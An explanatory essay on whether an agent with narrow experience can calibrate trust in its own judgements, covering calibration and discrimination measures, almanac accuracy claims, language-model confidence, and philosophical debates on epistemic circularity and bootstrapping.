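# Whether an Agent with Narrow Experience Can Calibrate Trust in Its Own Judgements

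## What does it mean for an agent to know how far to trust itself?

An agent, whether a person or a machine, has calibrated trust in its own judgements when its confidence in each belief matches how often beliefs of that kind turn out true. This is harder for an agent with narrow experience, which has learned from a single source, from one-sided evidence or in one kind of environment, or never finds out whether it was right. Philosophers treat the problem as one of self-trust, which is relying on one's own faculties and judgements without first proving them reliable. Psychologists study the problem in people, and machine-learning researchers now study it in programs that have to rate their own answers.

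Suppose a reader has learned everything she knows from one almanac. If a neighbour asks whether the coming winter will be colder than normal, she can give the almanac's forecast. If he asks how sure she is, she has much less to go on. She can recall how firmly the editors worded the forecast and check that it fits the other pages. The editors may also have printed a figure for their own accuracy, but it comes from the same people as the forecast.

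Real almanacs publish accuracy figures. Keating's *How Accurate Is The Old Farmer's Almanac?*, on the almanac's own website, reports an accuracy of about 80% on average and 88.9% for the winter of 2025–2026. A forecast counts as accurate if it correctly predicts whether the season will be warmer or colder, or wetter or drier, than normal in one representative city for each region. For that winter, Keating reports 83.3% for temperature and 94.4% for precipitation, which would be 15 and 17 correct forecasts out of 18 regions.

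Outsiders who checked the same almanac got much lower figures. The University of Washington's *On the Weather Forecasts made by the Old Farmer's Almanac* (2010) compares the almanac's monthly winter forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, from 1990 to 2002, with the recorded weather. The correlation was essentially zero for temperature and about −0.2 for precipitation. The article also cites a 1981 evaluation by John Walsh and David Allen, which found that forecasts for 32 stations across the United States had the right sign 50.7% of the time for temperature and 51.9% for precipitation, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These results do not strictly contradict Keating's, because she counts seasons and the others counted months, in different years. But a reader with only the almanac would never learn about the lower figures.

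### Reliability, calibration and discrimination

The reliability of a source or reasoner is the share of its answers to a given kind of question that are true. The kind of question must be specified because an almanac could be nearly perfect on sunrise times but no better than guessing on January temperatures, and a single overall figure would mislead a reader about both. A reader who simply repeats the almanac's answers is as reliable as the almanac, however much or little she trusts it.

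Her confidence is a separate matter. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the standard illustration, from Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events to which he gives a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. As a formula:

Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c

An agent is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c it uses, a share c of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. The entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the more general case with a calibration curve, which gives the actual probability of being right at each level of confidence. A calibrated person's curve is the straight line where confidence equals that probability. Other people's curves can bend away from the line by different amounts and in different directions at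 different levels, so a person may be too sure of her strong opinions and not sure enough of her weak ones.

Suppose the almanac reader answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table compares three policies for stating her confidence.

| Policy | Stated confidence | Answers | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always very sure | 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Always states her average | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
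| Sorts her answers | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

If the reader is always very sure of her answers, she is overconfident by 20 points. If she always states her average accuracy, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which 30 answers to throw away. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. She can be calibrated in this way by knowing only her average accuracy, but to sort her answers she needs some sense of which ones are weak.

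That further ability is discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for both of the reader's one-number policies and about 0.79 when she sorts. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, adding ten points to each of them would spoil her calibration without changing her AUROC.

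An agent can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who gets 60% on a general knowledge test. She rates every right answer as 90% likely to be correct and every wrong one as 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy, but she never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so her AUROC is a perfect 1. Psychologists sometimes use a simpler measure, average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones, as in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*. She scores only 10 points on that measure, while the almanac reader who sorts scores about 29 despite sorting less well. AUROC is the better measure of discrimination as defined here because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

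The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau set out how it breaks up:

Brier score = O + C − R

- O depends only on overall accuracy a, and equals a(1 − a).
- C is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share true at each level of confidence. It measures miscalibration.
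- R is the average squared gap between the share true at each level and the overall share true. It measures discrimination.

For the overconfident person in their example, O is 0.24, C is 0.262 and R is 0.24, which gives a score of 0.262. Someone equally accurate who says "60%" about everything has the same O, but C and R are both zero. Her score is 0.24, which is slightly better, even though she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. But once the overconfident person learns that her 90% answers are all right and her 80% answers are all wrong, she can relabel them as 100% and 0%, and her score drops to a perfect zero. Relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones for the person who always says 60%, because all her answers have the same label. Poor calibration with good discrimination is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination, provided that somebody supplies the answers.

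### Being calibrated, having reason to think so, and being entitled to self-trust

If an almanac's winter forecasts are right 80% of the time, and a reader is 80% confident in them because the editors printed that figure, she is calibrated. If the forecasts were right only half the time and nothing else changed, she would read the same pages and still be 80% confident, but she would be overconfident by 30 points. Calibration is a relation between her confidence and the world, and she can have it by luck.

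Having good reason to think oneself calibrated is different from being calibrated, and it requires evidence about one's own accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a person's track record, methods, circumstances and competences among such evidence. It adds that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of her own calibration curve on a given question. An agent can therefore have stronger or weaker reason to think itself calibrated.

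A reader's confidence can also fit her evidence and still be miscalibrated. Suppose she has good grounds to think it equally probable that an almanac is right 80% of the time and that it is right 50% of the time. Her expected reliability, the average of the possible reliabilities weighted by their probabilities, is 65%, so 65% is a sensible confidence for her to adopt. Yet she is sure to be miscalibrated, because 65% is 15 points too low if the almanac is the better one and 15 points too high if it is the worse one. Her confidence would match the share of true answers only across a large group of such readers, half of them with the better almanac and half with the worse.

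A third matter is entitlement, which means being permitted to trust one's own faculties without evidence that they are reliable. Everyone relies on eyesight and memory before checking them, and any check would have to use them. Philosophers disagree about whether and when people are entitled to do this. The encyclopedia's contrast between Socrates and Descartes helps to show how much depends on this trust. Socrates was sure that he did not know what virtue was, but he doubted particular answers and still trusted his means of inquiry, so he could go on questioning people in Athens. Descartes doubted sense perception itself, which made every belief based on it suspect.

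The almanac reader can doubt one forecast, as Socrates might, and check the other pages. If she doubts the whole almanac, she can investigate only with her senses and reasoning, which she has to trust. Even if she is entitled to trust them, she may not be calibrated, because a person can be entitled to trust a faculty that misleads her. Some philosophers go further and hold that rational belief requires a person to match her confidence to her expected reliability.

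### Four kinds of narrow experience

An agent's experience can be narrow in at least four ways. It can come from a single source, contain one-sided evidence, come from a single environment, or lack feedback on outcomes. An agent can have one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not fix another. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) offers a useful way to separate most of them by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she applies what she learned. The paper calls a learning environment kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if the mismatch is systematic. Its running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job candidates.

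An agent with a single source has no other source to check it against, so one error in it can spread to everything the agent believes. This is the almanac reader's most obvious handicap, but it need not last. She can write down each forecast, observe the winter and count how many forecasts were right. This gives her outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards, by a route independent of the judgement, whether it was right. The University of Washington's comparison is a more careful version of this check. A reader who checks one almanac against a thermometer may end up with a better idea of its reliability than a neighbour who owns ten almanacs and never compares their forecasts with the weather.

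Evidence is one-sided when a filter removes cases of one kind, and collecting more cases may not help because the filter acts on those too. In one version of Hogarth and colleagues' example, a manager hires only people who score above 10 on a test. She sees how well they perform, but never how the rejected candidates would have done. Mutual fund companies create the same gap when they drop their poorly performing funds, so an investor who averages the surviving funds overestimates past returns. Asking a second investor doesn't help if he has studied the same funds. The agent needs to know what the filter removed, but Hogarth and colleagues concede that it is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for observations one does not have.

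An agent confined to a single environment may have had full and honest feedback there, but that feedback may no longer be a reliable guide when the cases change. In another version of the example, the local university lowers its admission standards, the strongest candidates disappear from the applicant pool, and the manager does not notice. Her records remain accurate about past applicants, but she can't use them to determine whether the new ones are similar. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now faces. An almanac reader who has scored twenty winters of forecasts in Oregon and then moves to Florida also faces distribution shift, and she needs evidence about Florida before relying on her score there.

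The last shortage is the absence of outcome feedback. An agent may have many sources, balanced evidence and long acquaintance with its environment, and still never learn which of its answers were right. Feedback can also be worthless. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before other doctors could. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and he was always right, because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. He saw the outcome of every case, but the outcomes couldn't test his judgement because his examinations caused them. A record of correct predictions is evidence of good judgement only if the predictions would have failed had the judgement been wrong.

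### How a language model resembles the almanac reader

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write it. Developers collect a large body of writing, called a corpus, and run the program through it piece by piece. At each point the program gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After a very large number of such adjustments the program can continue a text it has never met, one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of n tokens, to a prompt x is the product of the separate steps, a formula that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give in more compact form:

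p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

At this stage the model is in much the same position as the almanac reader, because all its information comes from the corpus. At every token it gets feedback on which word came next, but not on whether the text is true. If every page of the corpus carried the same wrong forecast for January, a model that gave the forecast a probability near 1 would predict the text very well, as it was trained to do, but that probability would be a bad estimate of the weather.

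Unlike a single almanac, a corpus usually has many authors, and they disagree. One drawn from the web might well include both Keating's 80% and the University of Washington's correlation of zero. This disagreement is evidence about reliability that the reader of one almanac never gets, and a model can reflect it by dividing its probability between the rival answers. How strong the evidence is depends on whether the sources are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. A thousand web pages that copy one almanac count as one source. Developers also usually train a model further after the corpus stage, on people's ratings of its answers or on problems with checkable solutions. The checkable problems supply outcome feedback, but only on questions of that type.

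A model's confidence is also harder to define than a person's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities in the formula, the confidence a model states when a user asks for it, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, so researchers measuring its calibration have to specify which one they used.

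## Can a source be used to show that it is reliable?

When an almanac's editors print a figure for their own accuracy, they give self-verifying testimony, which is a source's statement that it is reliable. A reader who knows nothing about the weather except what the almanac tells her might check the figure by marking each forecast right or wrong, but she will mark them all right. Both arguments for the almanac's reliability are epistemically circular, because their premises are supported only by the source whose reliability they are meant to show. Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with such arguments but disagree about what it is. The answer affects how far anyone with a single source may believe it.

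### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) sets it over ten days. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember filling it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. Since she can see what the gauge reads, she concludes that this reading was correct. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

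This is bootstrapping, which means building a perfect track record for a source by checking its reports against themselves. Vogel used it to attack reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains the problem. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, and inference from a long record of success are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she comes to know that the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything else.

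Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. If the needle had moved at random, she would have believed whatever it showed and counted every reading as a success. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation. An agent is about to carry out a no-lose investigation of a claim if:

- she does not yet have justification for the claim;
- she knows that she will not end up with justification for its denial;
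- she knows that, if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

If reliabilism is true, and Roxanne knows this and can foresee how she will reason, she meets all three conditions before she looks at the gauge. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification must rule this out, except in some special cases such as those involving memory loss. His reason is the old idea that an investigation cannot support a conclusion it could not have undermined.

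He illustrates the point with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell stories of his love affairs, true ones if he has had any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester is a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true. But the king would have heard the same kind of stories if he weren't, so the king has learned nothing about the jester's past.

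Most real drivers are better placed than Roxanne to check a fuel gauge. Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that a driver can watch the needle fall as she drives and rise when she fills the tank. A faulty gauge might fail that test. The test works because she knows, without consulting the gauge, that driving uses fuel. Titelbaum removes such clues by imagining that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day before she looks, so she has no idea what pattern to expect.

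### Raymond and the stranger

Barnett compares Roxanne with Raymond, who visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander and has no evidence about which kind the islander is. He asks, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him.

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man himself. Raymond shouldn't simply believe the stranger, but asking him the question was a better test than anything Roxanne did, because the answer could have been unfavourable. Knights and knaves both say yes, the knights truthfully and the knaves falsely, but a fool says no half the time. If the stranger had said no, Raymond would have known he was talking to a fool.

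A "yes" is some evidence that the stranger is a knight, because a "no" would have been evidence against it. The "yes" makes it less likely that he is a fool, but it does not help distinguish knights from knaves, since both give that answer.

### The problem of easy knowledge

An obvious way to stop Roxanne is to forbid her to rely on the gauge until she knows that it is reliable. In 2002, Stewart Cohen proposed the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. He argued that any theory without this principle makes it too easy to learn that one's sources are reliable. A person could collect knowledge from a source and then use that knowledge to support the source's reliability, as Roxanne does. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. It also affects theories other than reliabilism, because a person can bootstrap whenever she can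 know things from good evidence without first knowing that the evidence is a reliable sign of the truth.

Another of Cohen's examples needs no track record. A table looks red, so a person believes that it is red. From this she concludes that it is not a white table under red lights. But a white table under red lights would have looked exactly the same to her.

To block Roxanne's reasoning, the rule must require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she knows the fuel level. Otherwise she might come to know both at the same moment. James Van Cleve raised this difficulty for coherentism, the theory that beliefs become knowledge by fitting together in a large enough system. A coherentist Roxanne would go through the same ten days of reasoning, except that her beliefs about the tank and the gauge would all become knowledge together at the end.

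The stricter rule leads towards scepticism. Under this rule, a person must know that a source is reliable before she can use it. To know that, she must know that some of its reports are true, which she can't learn from the source itself. If she turns to a second source, she must first know that it is reliable, which requires a third, and so on. Her supply of sources is limited, so she must eventually go back to one she has already used. This is a version of the ancient problem of the criterion. Applied to sight, memory and reasoning, the rule would leave her with no knowledge at all.

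Richard Fumerton nevertheless argued in a 1995 book that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception, memory to justify the reliability of memory, or induction to justify the reliability of induction. He called such attempts "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity" and argued that if reliabilism permits them, it is false.

Defenders of circular arguments reply that the ban itself leads to scepticism. If no source may support itself, a person's grounds for trusting her sources must eventually rest on some sources that nothing else supports. Under the ban, she can't justifiably believe that these fundamental sources are reliable, yet the trustworthiness of all the others depends on them. The defenders conclude that once she notices this, she shouldn't trust any source at all. This conclusion assumes that she may trust a source only if she can justifiably believe that it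 is reliable. A philosopher who thinks that people may trust their basic faculties by default can accept Fumerton's ban and reject that assumption.

Van Cleve instead accepts circular support. He argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism, and he prefers easy knowledge to no knowledge. Most philosophers who discuss Roxanne reject this view because it implies that she learns that her gauge is reliable.

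In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) had already explained how a circular argument might justify its conclusion. He considered an argument for the reliability of sense perception that lists many perceptual beliefs and reports that, say, 97% of them were true. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, somebody has to look out of the window, look at a photograph or read an instrument. The argument therefore depends on sense perception throughout, but it is not logically circular, because its premises do not include the claim that sense perception is reliable. A person assumes this only in practice, by believing what she sees.

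For Alston, whether perception can be used to show that it is reliable depends on what it takes to have justified premises. If a person is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch just because she seems to see one and has no reason to doubt it, she doesn't first need a justified belief that her senses are reliable. She can then use many such beliefs as premises in an argument that perception is reliable, a conclusion she had no justification for believing before. Alston argues against requiring more. If seeming to see a goldfinch must be combined with a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, it is hard to see why that combination would be enough without a further justified belief about it. The same problem would arise at every step, so he questions why we should impose the first requirement.

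He also admits that such an argument can't rationally persuade someone who truly doubts her senses, since she would doubt the premises too. Nor can it provide what he calls full reflective assurance, in which a person shows that she is justified in every belief she relies on. To show that she is justified in her premises, she would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception, which would make the argument logically circular.

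In a 1993 book, Alston added that anyone could likewise say that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. People usually ask whether a source is reliable because they want to tell good sources from bad ones, and Alston's defence can't help them do that. If one reader has a good almanac and another has a bad one, each can check the almanac's forecasts against the almanac itself and get a perfect score.

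### Circularity or misplaced trust?

Barnett traces Roxanne's mistake to the first morning. He holds that a person is justified in believing a source only if she has prior justification to believe that the source is reliable. Roxanne had none, so she wasn't entitled to believe that the tank was full, and reasoning from ten such beliefs could not justify her conclusion. Likewise, Raymond was no more entitled to believe what the stranger said about himself than anything the stranger might have said about the weather. Barnett calls this view reductionism because it reduces the fault in circular reasoning to the more general fault of trusting an unverified source on any matter.

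His opponents hold that circularity is a fault in its own right. Many of them would let Roxanne believe that the tank is full and object only when she uses that belief to show that the gauge is reliable. Kallestrup argues that bootstrapping suffers from a generalized kind of epistemic circularity. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) is more permissive. It argues against rejecting all reasoning of this type and holds that modest restrictions are enough to stop the case against reliabilism.

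Bondy argues that epistemically circular arguments are never legitimate. He holds that evidence can justify a belief only if it is not unreasonable to think that the belief would be true in most nearby situations where the evidence looked the same. Crystal balls and tea leaves can be used to support their own reliability, just as Roxanne's gauge can. Because there are so many such sources, he argues, it is unreasonable to expect a source to be reliable because it has passed its own test. If Roxanne already had a reason to trust the gauge, such as knowing that most car gauges work, her ten days of readings would add nothing to that reason.

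Barnett tests the opposing views with a chain of five statements:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

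Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the earlier statements. Barnett rejects (1). A philosopher who allows Roxanne to believe the gauge's reading of the tank has to reject a statement between (1) and the conclusion.

Blocking the argument at (2) is hard to accept because it means giving up closure, the principle that a person who is justified in believing something also has justification, from somewhere, for whatever she can see follows from it. If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", it follows that the reading is correct, and Roxanne can see that it follows. Cohen's table need not be a counterexample to closure. A person can't become justified in ruling out red lights by inferring their absence from the table's colour. Philosophers call this transmission failure, because the premise does not pass its justification on to the conclusion. But she may have some other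 reason to think that nobody has installed red lights, and if she does, her case is consistent with closure.

Roxanne has no other reason to think the reading correct. If closure holds, she wasn't justified in believing that the tank was full, which is what Barnett says. Transmission failure, the fault that Bondy finds in circular arguments, can explain why her reasoning adds no support. But to hold that her belief about the tank is justified while denying that she is justified in thinking the reading correct, a philosopher must also reject closure. Barnett finds it hard to see how Roxanne could reasonably stay undecided about something that must be true if her other beliefs are. Some philosophers answer that belief, disbelief and indecision are all unjustified in such a case.

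Small risks of error add up in the step from one day to ten, in (3), but ten readings are too few for this to matter. If Roxanne is 99.9% confident in each reading, she should be about 99% confident that all ten are correct. The risks matter more over a whole book, where an author can be justified in believing each sentence and still expect an error somewhere.

Accepting the perfect record but denying, at (4), that it justifies a belief in the gauge's reliability doesn't help much either. If a gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, the chance that it will be right ten times in a row is about one in ten million. Someone who believes that all ten readings were correct can't reasonably keep wondering whether the gauge works. In Titelbaum's version of the case, which needs no induction, Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she may believe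 a single reading, she can deduce that the gauge is reliable.

Melchior reaches a similar result for knowledge in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*. If people can get knowledge from a source before they know anything about its reliability, they must accept easy knowledge or deny closure. Melchior argues that this holds for inductive bootstrapping as well as deductive. If they must know something about the source's reliability first, they face scepticism. Checking one thermometer against another raises the same problem, since they then need to know whether the pair is reliable.

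For fuel gauges and strangers, the closure argument supports Barnett's view. It is more plausible that Roxanne should have doubted the first reading than that she may believe the tank is full while having no view about whether the gauge is right. But the argument doesn't refute the view that she should have doubted the reading and that circularity is an additional fault. One way to test that view is to consider what happens to a person who gives each reading exactly as much confidence as it deserves.

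### How much confidence an unverified source deserves

Barnett replaces the choice between belief and disbelief with degrees of confidence. Take a barometer that shows only "high" or "low", and suppose its owner thinks it equally probable that it is always right and that it shows one or the other at random. Its expected reliability is again a weighted average:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

When the barometer reads "low", she should be 75% confident that the pressure is low. The rule applies if she had no reason to expect one state more than the other and the barometer does not err more often in one direction. If she did have earlier evidence, she must combine it with the reading. With ER for expected reliability and p for her earlier confidence in what the source reports, her new confidence should be:

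ER × p / [ER × p + (1 − ER) × (1 − p)]

If she had thought low pressure only 20% probable, for example, a "low" reading would raise her confidence to about 43%.

Suppose she takes 100 readings, has no other evidence about the pressure, and is 75% confident in each one. She expects 75 to be correct on average, because she thinks it equally likely that all 100 are correct or that only about 50 are. She can't tell which from the readings, because a random barometer is as likely to show "low" as a good one. She is therefore just as unsure about the barometer as before. To be 90% confident in every reading, she would need to think it 80% probable that the barometer is always right, and the readings provide no reason to raise that probability from 50%.

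The graded rule also handles a case that Barnett's simpler rule misses. Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time and thinks the two equally probable. He already has good reason to believe it reliable, so he is entitled to 97.5% confidence in each reading. Instead, he becomes certain of each one. After 100 days he is certain that the barometer has never been wrong, and he infers that it is perfect. A hundred independently confirmed successes would have been excellent evidence, because a barometer that is right 95% of the time has only about a 0.6% chance of such a run. But Charles has confirmed none of them, so his conclusion comes entirely from the extra 2.5 percentage points of confidence he added each day.

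These examples suggest that overconfidence in a source's readings is enough to explain why bootstrapping fails. If a person starts with the right confidence in each reading, using the readings to judge the source's reliability neither helps nor harms her. She ends up overconfident in the source only if she was already overconfident in its readings.

Self-verifying testimony is a harder case for Barnett, because a source's word about itself can deserve less confidence than its word about other things. He imagines Carol on an island inhabited only by knights, who are always right, and fools, who are right half the time. She meets A and asks him about B, each of whom is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. A says that B is a knight, and Carol should be 3/4 confident in this claim. She then asks A about himself, and he says that he is a knight too. She should be only 2/3 confident in that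 claim, even though knights and fools are each as reliable about themselves as about others.

The table shows why by counting the answers to expect from 200 people in A's position, 100 knights and 100 fools, when half of the people they are asked about are knights.

| Question | True "yes" | False "yes" | True "no" | False "no" | Share of "yes" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is B a knight? | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 3/4 |
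| Are you a knight? | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both questions get 150 correct answers out of 200, but the errors are of different kinds. A fool who is wrong about B may be calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but a fool who is wrong about himself can only be claiming to be a knight, so every error about oneself is a false "yes". Barnett calls this selection bias and argues that it is not a special penalty for circularity. Similarly, when a medical test gives more false positives than false negatives, a positive result deserves less confidence than the test's overall accuracy would suggest.

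A's claim about himself is still evidence. It raises Carol's confidence that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas no number of readings could properly have raised Roxanne's confidence in her gauge. But Carol benefits from knowing that there are no knaves on her island.

Raymond has no such assurance. If he thinks knights, fools and knaves equally probable, he can picture 100 strangers of each kind. When he asks whether they are knights, all 100 knights say yes, all 100 knaves say yes, and so do 50 of the fools. Among those who say yes, 40% are knights, 20% are fools and 40% are knaves. The stranger's expected reliability after his answer is:

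40% × 100% + 20% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 50%

It was 50% before he spoke. Raymond has learned that the stranger is less likely to be a fool, but he has no more reason than before to believe the stranger's next answer.

The result depends on the starting probabilities being balanced, with a source that is always wrong as likely as one that is always right. Even then there are odd exceptions. Suppose a source might be right 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, with all six equally probable, and it claims to be right 0%, 80% or 100% of the time. A source that is always wrong could not make this claim, because the claim would be true. The source's expected reliability therefore rises from 50% to about 63%. Ordinary boasts do not have this structure. When an almanac reports 80% accuracy, a reader with no other evidence should ask whether a bad almanac would have reported a lower figure. If it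 would have reported the same one, the figure is no evidence of whether her almanac is good.

Barnett uses the balanced case to answer a defence of Descartes, who tried to establish by reasoning that reason can be trusted. Keith DeRose had argued that the attempt was not worthless, because using a faculty can reveal that it is unreliable, so a favourable result might have some value. Barnett replies that Descartes worried that a malevolent demon had designed his reason to mislead him. Using such a faculty would be expected to lead him to conclude that it is reliable, just as a knave would be expected to claim to be honest.

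Barnett applies his rule to external sources, such as instruments and other people. He thinks that a person may be justified in using her own faculties, including reason, without first having evidence that they are reliable. If he is right, his account gives no further reason to forbid her from using those faculties to check themselves.

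## May a reasoner trust itself by default, and when should it trust itself less?

Barnett allows people to use their own faculties before they have evidence that those faculties are reliable, but this permission needs a defence. Thomas Reid thought that reasoning could not provide one, just as a man of doubtful honesty cannot vouch for himself. Any proof that reasoning is trustworthy would itself use reasoning and, in the passage Barnett quotes, "the very point in question is, whether reasoning may be trusted". Reid instead treated the reliability of our natural faculties as a first principle, which people assume in every inquiry and do not have to prove. A critic may ask how he knew which principles count as first principles.

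### The problem of the criterion

The critic's question is a form of the problem of the criterion, which Sextus Empiricus set out in antiquity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces it to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? A person seems to need a method for telling true propositions from false ones, but she also seems to need some known truths to test a method on before she can choose it. She cannot begin if she needs each before the other.

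Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, distinguished three responses. A particularist assumes that certain propositions are true, such as that she has two hands, and judges methods by whether they get those propositions right. A methodist assumes a method and accepts whatever passes it. A sceptic concludes that there is nowhere to start. Chisholm argued that all three beg the question, because each begins with an assumption it cannot support.

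He still preferred particularism. He objected that a methodist's rule is far-reaching and arbitrary, and that empiricist methodism rules out much of what people ordinarily know. But his main point in favour of particularism was that we do know many things, and Robert Amico complained that this is what particularists assume.

A reader whose method is to believe whatever the almanac prints has an answer to every question it covers, but no way to find errors in those answers. A particularist reader needs some truths about the weather to test the almanac against. If she remembers that last January was mild, she can use that. But if everything she believes about the weather came from the almanac, her beliefs will always agree with it and so cannot test it.

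Chisholm himself started from a more modest rule, that a person may believe what she seems to see or remember unless something about the occasion makes her suspicious. This rule lets a reader trust her memory of a page, but it does not cover trust in the people who wrote it.

### What gives a person the right to trust herself?

Richard Foley, in a 2001 book, and Linda Zagzebski, in a 2012 book, defend self-trust by arguing that nobody can avoid it. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, reconstructs Foley's reasoning. Anyone who argues that her intellect is reliable must rely on her ability to see that one step follows from another and on her short-term memory to keep the steps in mind. Foley thinks the same kind of reliance is unavoidable for long-term memory, perception and introspection. A person who wants any beliefs at all must use these faculties. If she cannot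 avoid using them, she cannot be obliged to avoid using them, so she is permitted to use them.

Fricker accepts this argument but notes that the permission is weak, since it gives no positive reason to expect the faculties to be right. Foley adds a test in which a person reflects carefully on her beliefs and how she came by them. If the resulting picture of the world is coherent and implies that she is well equipped to learn about it, her beliefs are rational, because they would survive her own criticism. Foley admits that a brain in a vat, deceived about everything around it, could pass. Fricker thinks he worries too little that reflection might lead a person to conclude that her faculties are poor.

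The argument from unavoidability applies to the reader's eyesight, memory and reasoning, but not to the almanac, which she can stop using. Foley's test of reflection does apply to what she has learned from the almanac, but narrow experience makes the test easier to pass. Someone who has read ten almanacs will find contradictions and have to decide which claims to accept, while the reader of one well-edited almanac may find none because the editors removed them before printing.

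Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that people have an unearned entitlement to certain presuppositions. For example, someone reading a thermometer presupposes that her eyes work. On Wright's account, she may take this on trust if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The entitlement permits her to rely on her eyes without giving her evidence that they work.

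A reader with a thermometer has no such entitlement to trust the almanac, because she can check its forecasts by relying only on her eyes and memory, which she already trusts. The case is less clear for a reader with no other way to learn about the weather, who has no reason to think the almanac wrong and nothing more secure to check it against. But the same would be true if she had grown up with a book of astrology, and an entitlement that covered both books would not help her tell a good source from a bad one.

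Michael Bergmann, also in 2004, argued that circular support for a source is harmful only when the person already doubts the source or is unsure about it. If she doubts her memory, she cannot properly settle the doubt by remembering its successes. If the question has never come up, she can properly use her memory to conclude that it is reliable. This defence could extend to the almanac, since a child who has read nothing else may never have doubted it. But she has no doubts partly because her experience is narrow, and the defence stops applying as soon as a neighbour makes her wonder how reliable the forecasts are.

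Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, also distinguishes harmless circular reasoning from bad. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to call a witness reliable solely because he says he is. But when a witness has given extensive testimony, a person may judge his reliability by examining that testimony critically.

A reader can check an almanac's extensive testimony for contradictions, such as two different sunrise times for the same place and day, which would show that at least one figure is wrong. If she finds no contradictions, she has some reason to think the editors were careful, but much less reason to think they can predict January temperatures, since a careful editor can make false forecasts consistent.

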